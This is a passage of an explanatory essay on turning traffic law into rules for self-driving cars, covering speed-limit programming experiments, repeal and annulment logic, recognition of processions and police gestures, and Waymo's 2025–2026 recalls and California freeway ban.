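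The formula also omits the word "generally". If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, the car behind is too close through no fault of its own. The designer therefore has to add another number for how long the car may take to restore the gap.

### Too slow in Mountain View

The Google car that California police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone was one of the company's small, rounded prototypes. Korosec (2015), in *Here's What Happens When Google's Self-Driving Car Drives Too Slow*, reports that a motorcycle officer pulled it over in Mountain View. Google capped these cars at 25 mph, which in effect turned the vague term "a safe speed" into a number. That cap satisfied both the demand for safety and the ban on impeding traffic on quiet residential streets, but on a busy main road the same caution got the car stopped for impeding traffic.

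Prakken reports that the police considered the slow driving a violation, but the officer did not issue a ticket, and it is less clear whether the driving was unlawful. The police explained that the prototypes belonged to a class of small electric vehicles that California allows on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph. Vehicles in this class may not have a top speed above 25 mph, and the rule against impeding traffic makes an exception for a low speed "in compliance with law".

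The rule's exception for safe operation might have covered a prototype with limited sensors, but not a car that could drive just as safely at 35. Google had set the cap for all these cars in advance, but the rule depends on the traffic and the road at the time. Prakken notes that human drivers usually know from experience when they are going too slowly, and asks whether a car can have the same common sense.

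On two-lane roads where overtaking is unsafe, California requires a slow vehicle with five or more others queuing behind it to pull off at the next suitable place. This test depends on the actual queue, which a car can measure by counting the vehicles behind it. Designers could use a similar test on other roads, though they would have to choose the number.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

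A posted limit of 35 mph seems to leave nothing to interpret. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson reported an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point. They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, along with the speed limits on the route. Each worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets. One group was told to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

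The commute lasted an hour. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If, for example, the sensor took one reading per second and the car spent ten minutes above the limit, the same drive would result in anywhere from 0 to 600 tickets.

Much of the difference came from choices that the speed limit does not settle. A programmer had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or a run of readings counted as one, whether the duration of the speeding mattered, and how much speeding to tolerate. Police officers usually overlook 5 or 10 mph over the limit, and on hills the Prius exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to it. The written specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. When the researchers asked, nearly all the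 students said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one exception, a student who would agree if she could build in a way out for herself.

The full range of results is partly due to the study's design, since the groups had different instructions and the students had no legal training. A self-driving car also has an easier task, because it doesn't have to count offences. But its program must still handle hills, and the legal limit doesn't determine what speed the program should aim for. If the speed control can overshoot by 2 mph, the car must aim for 33 mph to be sure of staying within a 35 mph limit, and will then drive more slowly than most of the traffic around it.

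### Agreeing on the numbers

Prakken's proposed joint standards could settle these numbers. He suggests that insurers' internal guidelines for settling liability among themselves might be a useful source. He expects standards to be harder to develop for broad clauses such as Article 5 WVW. He also wants every standard linked to the provision it implements, so that lawyers can check one against the other.

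One objection is that engineers would then be making law. Robohub reports that Shay and her colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their experiment. They found that details that look technical can change the result so much that someone with rule-making authority should decide them. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes how fifteen teams turned part of the American bankruptcy code into software that advises the public. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the programs gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student. The participants did not notice the errors. Escher and colleagues warn that such changes to the law escape democratic oversight.

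A formula can gain authority in the same way. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) lists liability, regulations and standards among the possible uses of RSS rules. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, use the RSS distance to define danger in their formal version of an international testing standard, and find that it leaves few parameters to adjust. If enough engineers adopt the formula because it is convenient, a court may treat it as the meaning of "safe distance", even though a company wrote it and no legislature voted on it.

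The objection is a good reason to involve public authorities, but a weak reason to have no standards. Every manufacturer that sells a self-driving car has already chosen a braking rate for yellow lights. Without a standard, it makes that choice alone and doesn't have to disclose it. A public committee at least has to state its figure, and others can test it on sample cases. Teams of students working for a short time are a poor guide to what a standards body could do with months of review. However, their failure to notice mistakes suggests that including a lawyer is not enough.

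A standard may also differ from the law on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026) examines such a gap in baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes. The rulebook defines the strike zone by the batter's knees and torso, while the system uses fixed percentages of his height. For cars, a standard that requires a longer following distance than the law does merely restricts what manufacturers may build, but one that permits a shorter distance would amend the law, which only the legislature should do.

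Regulators have adopted both numbers and vague standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which leaves the detail for later. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that steer a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads, includes a table of minimum distances to the vehicle ahead, such as 20.8 metres at 50 km/h. The table stops at 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, and was not extended when amendments in 2022 raised that limit to 130 km/h. At higher speeds, the car has to follow the distance rules of the country it is in. In Germany that means a distance "large enough" to stop safely, so the manufacturer must decide how hard the car ahead might brake.

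## Rules that change

When the 2022 amendments raised the speed limit in UN Regulation No. 157, they left its distance table ending at the old limit. This problem arises at every amendment for a program that contains a whole traffic code, because changing one provision can affect others whose wording stays the same. The program also has to keep the old text. If a driver speeds in March, the limit changes in April and the case reaches court in May, the judge still needs the March limit, which the program could not provide if a programmer had deleted it.

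Laws are amended and repealed at irregular intervals, and the work of updating legal programs to match limited their practical use, as Bench-Capon and Coenen noted in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992).

### Repeal and annulment

A rule has several dates. Parliament passed the British Nationality Act in 1981, but it came into force only on 1 January 1983. A rule may also apply to events that happened before it was in force. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) gives the example of an invented tax rule, in force from 1 January, that sets a top rate of 50% for anyone who earned more than $100,000 in the previous year. On 15 February the legislature cuts the rate to 30%. An employee who files her return on 20 January comes under the 50% rate, but if she waits until after 15 February, she comes under the 30% rate on the same income.

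Legislatures and courts can also remove a rule in two ways. A repeal usually ends it for the future and leaves its past effects alone. An annulment treats the rule as invalid from the start, so its past effects go too. (The line is not always sharp, since some repeals cancel some past effects.)

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on a street from 50 to 30 km/h on 1 April. A car drives there at 45 km/h on 20 March and again on 10 April. On 1 June the town returns to the old limit, either because the council repeals the new one or because a court annuls it.

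| Date of the question | Drive on 20 March | Drive on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Lawful | Speeding |
| 15 June, after a repeal | Lawful | Speeding |
| 15 June, after an annulment | Lawful | Lawful |

The answer depends on two dates, that of the drive and that of the question. Governatori and Rotolo extend defeasible logic, the method that settled the conflict over the officer at the junction, so that it records both. They treat the legal system as a series of versions, each of which has its own timeline of rules. In simplified form, the 30 km/h rule looks like this:

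```
version of 1 May:
    limit30 is in force from 1 April

version of 15 June, after a repeal:
    limit30 is in force from 1 April and void from 1 June

version of 15 June, after an annulment:
    limit30 is empty from 1 April
```

A void rule stays on the record but no longer produces conclusions, while an empty rule has no content at all from the given date. In both cases the version of 1 May survives, so the program can still explain why a judge convicted the driver in May. (Many countries also give defendants the benefit of a milder law passed before the verdict, which would need a further rule.)

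An annulment must also undo the rule's consequences. Suppose the April drive led to penalty points, and the points led to the suspension of the driver's licence. A repeal leaves all of this in place. If the rule is annulled instead, the logic marks the speeding offence as annulled, then the points that depended on it, then the suspension, except where a conclusion has independent support. If the driver was also convicted of drink-driving and that alone justifies a suspension, the points are annulled but her licence stays suspended.

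This method is complex. Its inventors at first thought that simpler methods, which revise one set of rules without a second timeline, could not handle retroactive changes. But Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, found that the simpler methods can capture some important aspects of repeal and annulment, under certain restrictions.

Sometimes the law stays the same but the facts come to light late. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* (Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, 1987), an account of putting British welfare law into a program, discusses a claimant called John. An official decides that John was not entitled to benefit on some earlier date, and John then wins an appeal. The program has to distinguish the date John became entitled from the date the office began to believe he was.

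### Linking each rule to its provision

In the early 1990s, Bench-Capon and Coenen were helping to build a program for compensation claims against British Coal. Each year, courts issued 10 to 20 judgments in the company's own cases and about five relevant ones against other employers. There were also up to 20 new statutory instruments, 10 technical instructions and 10 to 15 policy decisions. The company expected another 30 or so changes in what its claims officers needed to know, for example when doctors accepted that a substance could cause dermatitis. Together these could add up to 100 changes a year at unpredictable times, so updating the program annually would not have been enough.

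The remedy described in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992) is isomorphism, which means keeping the formal version of a law matched to its text, provision by provision. One provision may become several formal rules, but each rule must draw on only one provision. For example, a section that grants a status to anyone who meets condition Q, or both R and S, becomes two rules in Prolog, both linked to that section. If the legislature amends the section, the maintainer uses the links to find the two rules and rewrites them. A lawyer can use the same links to check the program against the statute.

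The method also made the work easier to divide. Two of the three developers had never built a legal system, yet the team produced a pilot in six person-months. Bench-Capon and Coenen admit that one project proves little.

Marek Sergot, of the British Nationality Act group, objected that legislation is often a mess after years of amendment, and that a program copying its structure will be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that the legislature will keep amending the existing text, so if a programmer has reorganised the law into something more elegant, each amendment will require a fresh interpretation of the whole.

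Their reply is convincing, but they overstate what the method can do. They write that if the representation is truly isomorphic, an amendment will affect only the rules linked to the amended text. Only those rules need rewording, but the amendment can also change what follows from other rules. When the Dutch government rewrote the clause of Article 1 RVV on driving instructors, it changed who counts as a driver, and therefore whom Article 3 obliges to keep right. The link from Article 1 shows the maintainer which definition to rewrite, but she has to find the affected duties by some other means.

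The British Supplementary Benefits Act excluded medical and dental needs from the calculation of a claimant's requirements, but then allowed regulations to include or exclude anything. Bench-Capon and colleagues found that they could learn whether any regulation had done so only by looking through the entire body of legislation, in a volume of about 600 pages. They suggested building a separate database of the cross-references between provisions.

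Compiled exceptions are hard to maintain for the same reason. In the compiled version of the RVV, the rule for Article 3 includes conditions from Articles 13, 17, 47 and 82, and isomorphism forbids this mixing. According to Governatori and colleagues, Giovanni Sartor objected in 1992 that somebody has to redo the compilation whenever the legislature adds, amends or repeals a rule. Prakken proposes keeping a faithful version and having a computer generate the compiled one, which removes most of the work. The designer still has to check the result, because a new article that creates an exception to Article 13 may make her policy of taking the fastest lane in a jam unlawful without changing the text of Article 13.

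Staying close to the text does not settle which formal version to write. According to Governatori and colleagues, *Isomorphism and argumentation* (2009), by Bench-Capon and Thomas Gordon, showed that several formal versions of the same legislation can all count as isomorphic but differ in which side has to prove what.

### The law of this street, now

A self-driving car has less use for past versions of the law than a court does. It needs the rules in force as it drives, and it cannot redo a journey if those rules are later changed retroactively. People who investigate its conduct do need past versions, so its log should record which version it applied. For instance, if a court retroactively annuls an order that let driverless taxis use a bus lane, the owner may have to answer for journeys that looked lawful at the time.

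Keeping track of the rules currently in force is harder. Many of the rules that bind a driver are on signs, and designers commonly store the positions of signs and traffic lights on a digital map. Prakken points out that the map may not yet show a permanent change, and may never show a temporary one, such as a stop sign at roadworks. Google said in 2014 that its cars could identify almost all unmapped stop signs, and would remain safe if they missed one because they constantly monitored traffic and pedestrians.

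Google's answer covers only the danger of a collision. If a car misses a sign that closes a lane to protect road workers, it cannot infer from the absence of obstacles that it must stay out of the lane. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a fatal crash in China among recent failures to comply with traffic law. A Xiaomi car reached a diversion marked with barriers and did not follow the rules for the work zone.

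Even a permanent rule may have different effects at different times. Governatori and Rotolo use the water restrictions that applied in South East Queensland in January 2007. Watering gardens was generally banned, but odd-numbered houses could water on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. In their logic, the rules stay fixed and the priority between them varies with the day. A bus lane that is open to cars outside rush hour can be treated the same way. To follow that rule, the car needs a correct clock and calendar as well as a correct map.

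### Amending a trained system

If a car's software contains explicit rules, an engineer can at least find the one to change. Many cars rely instead on a learned driving policy, a neural network that developers train on examples until it produces suitable steering and braking. That network contains no separate rule for Article 3 that an engineer could delete.

Suppose a city allows drivers to turn right at a red light but will ban this from 1 July. The network has learned from thousands of human drivers who made the turn. Its developers could retrain it on new examples, but before July nobody in the city has a reason to obey the new rule, so there are hardly any recordings of drivers there obeying it. The developers would have to take examples from other cities or simulate them. Retraining can also alter behaviour unrelated to red lights, so they would need to repeat their other tests.

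Alternatively, the developers could leave the network alone and add a constraint that rejects any plan to turn right on red. This is quick, and it can take effect at midnight on the day the rule changes. But the network will keep generating plans to make the turn, and the car may creep forward and brake again at every red light unless they test how the two parts work together.

Jian and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of traffic scenes, asked what Chinese law required in each, and scored the overlap between its wording and the correct answer from 0 to 1. On things a driver must do, the model scored 0.234 without further training and only 0.265 after further training on the text of the traffic laws. Their method, which keeps the legal provisions outside the model and looks up those that fit the scene, scored 0.733. The model was small, with about eight billion parameters, and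 it was writing requirements rather than driving. Still, the result suggests that training a model on the text of a new statute is a poor way to make it apply that statute.

Storing the provisions separately also makes them easier to replace. Each one carries tags for the circumstances in which it applies, such as a type of junction, and the system retrieves it only if the scene has all of those tags. In a test of automatic tagging, about a quarter of the assigned tags were wrong on average. One extra tag can hide a provision. For example, if the system mistakenly tags a rule about traffic lights with "crosswalk", it will not retrieve the rule at a light without a crosswalk. Someone therefore has to check the tags after each amendment.

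### Rules sent to the car

Authorities could avoid some of these problems by sending the rules to vehicles directly. California now does this for emergencies. Under regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026, local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic message that closes an area to driverless vehicles (geofencing). According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no other driverless vehicles may enter until the incident is over. If a manufacturer doesn't comply, the state can restrict or suspend its permit.

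The company has two minutes to give the instruction, but the announcement sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave. That is sensible, since a car may be stuck behind a fire engine or have a passenger getting in or out.

Such an order leaves the car much less to interpret. The message defines the area, so the car does not have to recognise a fire or read a policeman's gestures. But the car needs a working connection, and it has to know that the message is genuine and when it has expired. California's regulations also show that adopting a rule is different from putting it into effect, because some provisions applied at once and others will follow in stages.

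Ordinary traffic rules are moving in the same direction more slowly. British local authorities set speed limits, one-way streets and loading bans on particular roads through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents written for people. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require authorities to supply this information digitally for a central service. The International Organization for Standardization has been developing specifications, ISO 24315, for managing electronic traffic regulations and delivering them to vehicles. A car can receive a new limit from such a register before it reaches the sign. But the register won't include a sign that a road crew put up ten minutes ago unless the crew also enters it, so the law has to specify which prevails when the two differ.

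Without official data, developers can build their own. Jian and colleagues used OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, to attach legal requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. They tested the resulting map in simulated traffic. The map shows that this can be done on a large scale, but someone would have to revise it whenever a council changed a limit, and no authority guarantees its accuracy.

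### Is traffic law small and stable?

Prakken expects traffic law to be easier to maintain than social security, tax or immigration law because it is small and stable. The evidence supports him on size. Jian and colleagues divided four national Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering a single scenario, whereas the British welfare program needed some 450 clauses to cover about 90% of the rules on entitlement to one benefit.

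His judgement on stability holds for the national code, but many of the rules that bind a driver are outside it. In March 2020 the Dutch government used road signs to cut the daytime limit on motorways to 100 km/h, while Article 21 RVV still gives 130 km/h. A program with a perfect copy of the RVV but no data on the signs would drive 30 km/h too fast during the day.

Prakken was also writing about one country. A company that runs robotaxis in many cities has to keep up with rule changes in all of them. If it operates in 25 places and each alters four relevant rules a year, it has 100 changes to make, as many as British Coal had in a busy year. The changes take effect on different dates, and each may require new tests. A driverless car also keeps applying the old rule until somebody updates it, whereas British Coal's claims officers could read a new judgment and apply it the same afternoon,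 even if the program was out of date.

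## Commonsense knowledge and recognising the facts

A car with a complete and current copy of the traffic code can't apply any of it until it has worked out what is happening around it. The drafters of the RVV wrote for people, who do this without effort. Article 15a allows road users onto a railway crossing only if they can drive straight on and clear it completely. Article 24 forbids parking in a place meant for loading goods. Prakken lists these among the many conditions that are clear to people but require recognition or judgement from a car. Some concern objects, such as a tunnel or a roundabout, and others concern positions ("just before", "blocking"), other people's behaviour, or how much a driver can see.

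The older programs did not have to recognise the facts because a user typed them in using the statute's own terms. Researchers also worked on nationality, tax and benefits, where official forms require only specific facts, such as a date of birth or an income. Even the language model that Jian and colleagues tested on Chinese traffic law received each scene as a written description, so someone had already selected the relevant facts.

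A self-driving car starts with camera images and distances measured by radar and laser. None of this data is labelled "pedestrian", let alone "person who moves with difficulty". Prakken cites a 2016 study by Anderson and colleagues for the view that making sense of sensor data is probably the hardest part of designing a fully autonomous car.

### Article 16 and the funeral procession

Article 16 RVV forbids road users to cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession. Leenes and Lucivero used it in 2014 as an example of a rule that requires a car to classify vehicles. The rule itself is easy to program:

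```
driver must not drive between vehicles V and W
    if  V and W belong to the same funeral procession
    and W follows V
```

An advisory program would ask its user whether V and W belong to the same procession. Now suppose a self-driving car reaches a junction without signs, and its route goes straight on. A hearse and nine other cars are crossing from its left.

The car first has to detect the vehicles in the line, separating each one from the background and from the others and measuring its position and speed. At this stage, it represents the hearse only as a moving box about six metres long. If a parked van hides part of the line, the car may detect only four of the ten vehicles.

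It then has to classify what it has found. A neural network can learn to recognise a hearse from its shape and long windows if it has seen enough pictures of hearses. The mourners' cars are harder, because they are ordinary cars. They may carry flags, but a flag can be missing or too small to make out. They are part of a procession mainly because of what they are doing together, which a picture of one car does not show.

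So the car needs to recognise the funeral procession. It could group the vehicles by their equal speed and short gaps, and by the hearse at the front. People also know that mourners follow a coffin to the cemetery, that an empty hearse returning to the garage leads nobody, and that a taxi that ends up behind the last mourner is not part of the funeral. The car must also retain its earlier conclusions. If the fifth driver falls behind and leaves a gap of 60 metres, the hearse may be out of sight by the time the gap reaches the junction. A program that classifies each moment separately would then classify the road as ordinary, with plenty of room to cross.

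Finally, the car has to predict what the mourners will do. It is coming from their right, so the general rule in Article 15 would require them to let it go first. If it expects them to follow that rule, it will drive into the gap. But the mourners will probably keep following the hearse, and then the car's failure to recognise the funeral will lead to a collision.

Rare categories cause a further difficulty. Suppose that a car meets 100,000 ordinary lines of traffic for every funeral procession, and that its software recognises 95% of processions and mistakes only one in 1,000 ordinary lines for a procession.

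| What the car meets | Reports a procession | Reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 procession | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 ordinary lines | 100 | 99,900 |

About 99 of every 100 reports are false, although the software is right 99.9% of the time. The designer can demand stronger evidence, but the car will then miss more real processions. For Article 16 she can probably accept the false alarms, since each delays the car by only a few seconds. The same problem is more serious on a motorway, where a car that brakes for a nonexistent closure may cause an accident.

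### A police officer's raised hand

Prakken's evidence on what cars could recognise comes from a 2014 article by the journalist Lee Gomes. At the time, Google's car detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. It would avoid running over a police officer at the roadside, but would not recognise that he was waving frantically for traffic to stop. At a complicated junction missing from its map, it might resort to driving very slowly and cautiously. Prakken inferred in 2017 that recognising types of people was still largely beyond the technology, and that interpreting gestures and eye contact would also be hard.

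That description is now out of date. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, says in a statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that it provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Its cars can recognise an officer who is directing traffic. In Los Angeles in January 2026, a car approaching a green light began to slow for a uniformed officer standing partly in the road, according to Waymo's own account in a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026).

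A machine must also keep obeying an order to stop when it can no longer see the officer who gave it. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report, recounts Waymo's explanation. The car recognised the order to stop and obeyed it, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on, although nobody had waved it forward, and collided with another vehicle. The software had not adequately retained the order while the officer was hidden.

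A second report on Platform Aeronaut probably describes the same crash, though it doesn't give the exact day. It puts the collision in Austin, Texas, and the speed at 8 mph. The other driver had entered the junction because an officer directed her to, so she was relying on the Waymo to stay put. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars had to be towed. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

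The small defeasible-logic program for an officer at a junction would make the same mistake. Its rule r82 applies if an "officer signals her to stop", and the program drops the duty as soon as it can no longer prove that condition. The rule was fine for an adviser, whose user would know that an officer behind a lorry is still there. A car needs a condition with a memory:

```
driver must wait
    if  an officer has signalled her to stop
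    and no officer has since waved her on
    and the police are still directing traffic
```

The last line covers the case where an officer finishes his work and leaves without waving to anybody. Without it the car would wait for ever, but to apply it the car has to judge from what it can see whether the officer has left or is merely out of view. A human driver would look for his motorcycle, or notice that the traffic lights are working again.

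The car also has to decide whose gestures it must obey. Article 82 RVV covers authorised officials who are identifiable as such. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A bystander at an accident may give sensible directions that have no legal force. The car could treat them as evidence of danger and slow down under Article 5 WVW, but they would not entitle it to cross on red.

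### Expecting what others will do

A driver who waits until other people have moved often reacts too late. Prakken suggests that a car might start from a general expectation that road users will more or less behave as they should. It would first have to classify each road user, because pedestrians, cyclists and tram drivers have different duties. The expectation also needs exceptions, since Dutch courts expect motorists to allow for pedestrians' and cyclists' mistakes. A car could therefore plan on a cyclist giving way, while making sure it can stop if he doesn't.

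A machine can recognise a situation correctly and still act wrongly because it makes a bad prediction, as Waymo cars did around American school buses in the autumn of 2025. Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explained the failure in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

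The cars had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus. But Waymo had also designed them not to obstruct "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed the way the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars then concluded that they might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear its path while the arm was still out. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. It sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars in November and filed the recall in December. (A recall of this kind is a software update, and no car has to go back to a workshop.)

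This was partly a failure to recognise the facts and partly a failure to rank the rules. The cars identified the bus but misjudged whether they needed to move out of its way. Almost any adult knows that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave. The software then ranked clearing the way above the duty to stay put. Getting either the judgement or the ranking right would have prevented the offence. Waymo changed the ranking, so that moving out of the way no longer takes precedence over waiting for the school bus. This is safer than correcting only the judgement, because it works even if the cars misjudge a bus again.

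The update may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars to find out whether it had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. A better ranking will not make a car stop if the car doesn't detect the stop arm.

### Driving between the cones

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo describes two groups of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

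In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo says this happened because the cars did not recognise the signs. Better priorities would not have helped, because a car cannot rank a closure it has not recognised.

The second group is less clear. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. According to Waymo, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars recognised the zone and entered it anyway. Any that did would have identified the facts correctly but given priority to the wrong rule.

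A fixed ranking with construction zones at the top would not be a good answer either. When a lorry overturns just ahead, the closed lane may be the safest place to go if it is empty, but about the worst if people are working there. So the right order depends on further facts that the car has to recognise.

Waymo's update addressed both explanations by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a more suitable priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in one, which resembles the "listen" option at the railway crossing. All affected cars had the update by the end of June. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported at the end of July that freeway service was returning, starting in Phoenix, with what Waymo called "advanced scene recognition".

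The problem came back in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to Tiền Phong, they failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November Waymo changed where its cars could operate to keep them away from such closures. Three days later, three more drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 cases. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

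A single traffic cone is easy to detect, but a car must also recognise that the whole row, including the gaps, marks a closure. A person sees a gap between two cones as part of the barrier, even though it may be wide enough for a car. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's cars have trouble with such details because the company has moved towards software that learns driving from examples instead of following engineers' written rules. Familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement can then mislead it. His view, reported in Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, fits the incidents, but Waymo's June filing does not mention this cause. Clubic adds that in town, braking briefly is often enough to get a car out of a confusing situation. At around 100 km/h, the car needs much more room to stop,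 and a remote operator may not answer in time.

### The police traffic break

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind California Highway Patrol officers who were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan describes this as a manoeuvre in which one or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This leaves an empty stretch of road ahead where others can remove debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo tried to get past. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

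Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first time he saw one he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving across the road with his lights on clearly didn't want anyone to overtake. Hogan worked this out without a definition or earlier examples, by assuming that the officer had a reason for driving so oddly and that the reason probably concerned the drivers behind.

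A program that contained only the Dutch rules would lack most of that reasoning. Article 82 RVV requires road users to follow instructions that officials give verbally or by gestures, and Article 83 requires them to stop when a police vehicle displays a stop sign. In a traffic break, an officer may do neither. A car could look for a raised hand and an illuminated sign, correctly find neither, and conclude that it was free to overtake. After this incident, a programmer will presumably add a rule about weaving police cars, but that rule will cover only this manoeuvre, and the police can improvise others.

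It is not clear which kind of failure this was. The car may have mistaken the patrol cars for slow traffic, or it may have recognised that they were blocking the road and still given its own progress a higher priority. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, leans towards the first explanation for incidents like these. He says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgements about it, but often cannot understand the context.

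On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It made the order public six days later. According to CBS News, the DMV found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Besides the traffic break, the DMV cited three cars that had driven into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which Potter dates to 5 November. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

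The order remains in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, so recognition alone will not satisfy it. Infobae reported on 25 November 2026 that the restriction was still unresolved.

### Safe driving and lawful driving

These failures are a small part of Waymo's driving. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes per million miles are falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but it also had more cars on the road. The analysis doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers. There have also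 been more serious incidents, and federal investigators are examining one in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in a period when, at half a million trips a week, they made nearly three million trips. Most of those trips went nowhere near a closed freeway lane, so the rate per trip understates how often the cars fail when they encounter one. A better measure would be the share of closures the cars handled correctly, which requires a count of all the closures they encountered.

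A low crash rate also does not prove that a car obeys the law. The 12 school-bus citations and the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes involved no collisions, so the crash figures do not include them. In the school-bus filing, Waymo points out that the sensors designed to detect people and avoid collisions kept working as its cars drove past the buses. But traffic rules often deal with dangers nobody can see yet. The duty to wait for a school bus protects a child who is still hidden behind it, and a car that reacts only to the people it detects may have too little time to brake when the child appears.

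## What differs when the machine must act by itself

Advisory programs left many jobs to their users, including recognising a closed motorway lane. In 2016, when few machines in practical use had to make difficult legal decisions, Prakken set out five general differences between advising people about the law and having to act lawfully. The machine judges its own conduct, often with nobody to check the result. It judges actions it is about to take rather than past ones. It does not have to explain itself, its cases are mostly routine, and it has other aims besides obeying the law. In a 2017 paper, he added that the machine has no opponent. Robotaxis have since made millions of trips, and some of these claims have held up better than others.

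### Help from a distance

Prakken expects that in many cases people will be unable to check or override the machine's decision. Robotaxi companies nevertheless employ people who can intervene remotely. A remote assistant, sometimes working from another country, gives guidance when a car requests it, while a remote driver can take control of the car. The California DMV introduced training and permit requirements for both roles in its 2026 regulations.

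In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at the dead lights and in the middle of intersections, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) adds that they were waiting for confirmation from human operators. A motor-racing site is a weak source for this claim, but the claim would explain why so many cars got stuck at once. The legal question was easy, because a driver in California who comes to a dead traffic light must stop and may then proceed with caution when it is safe.

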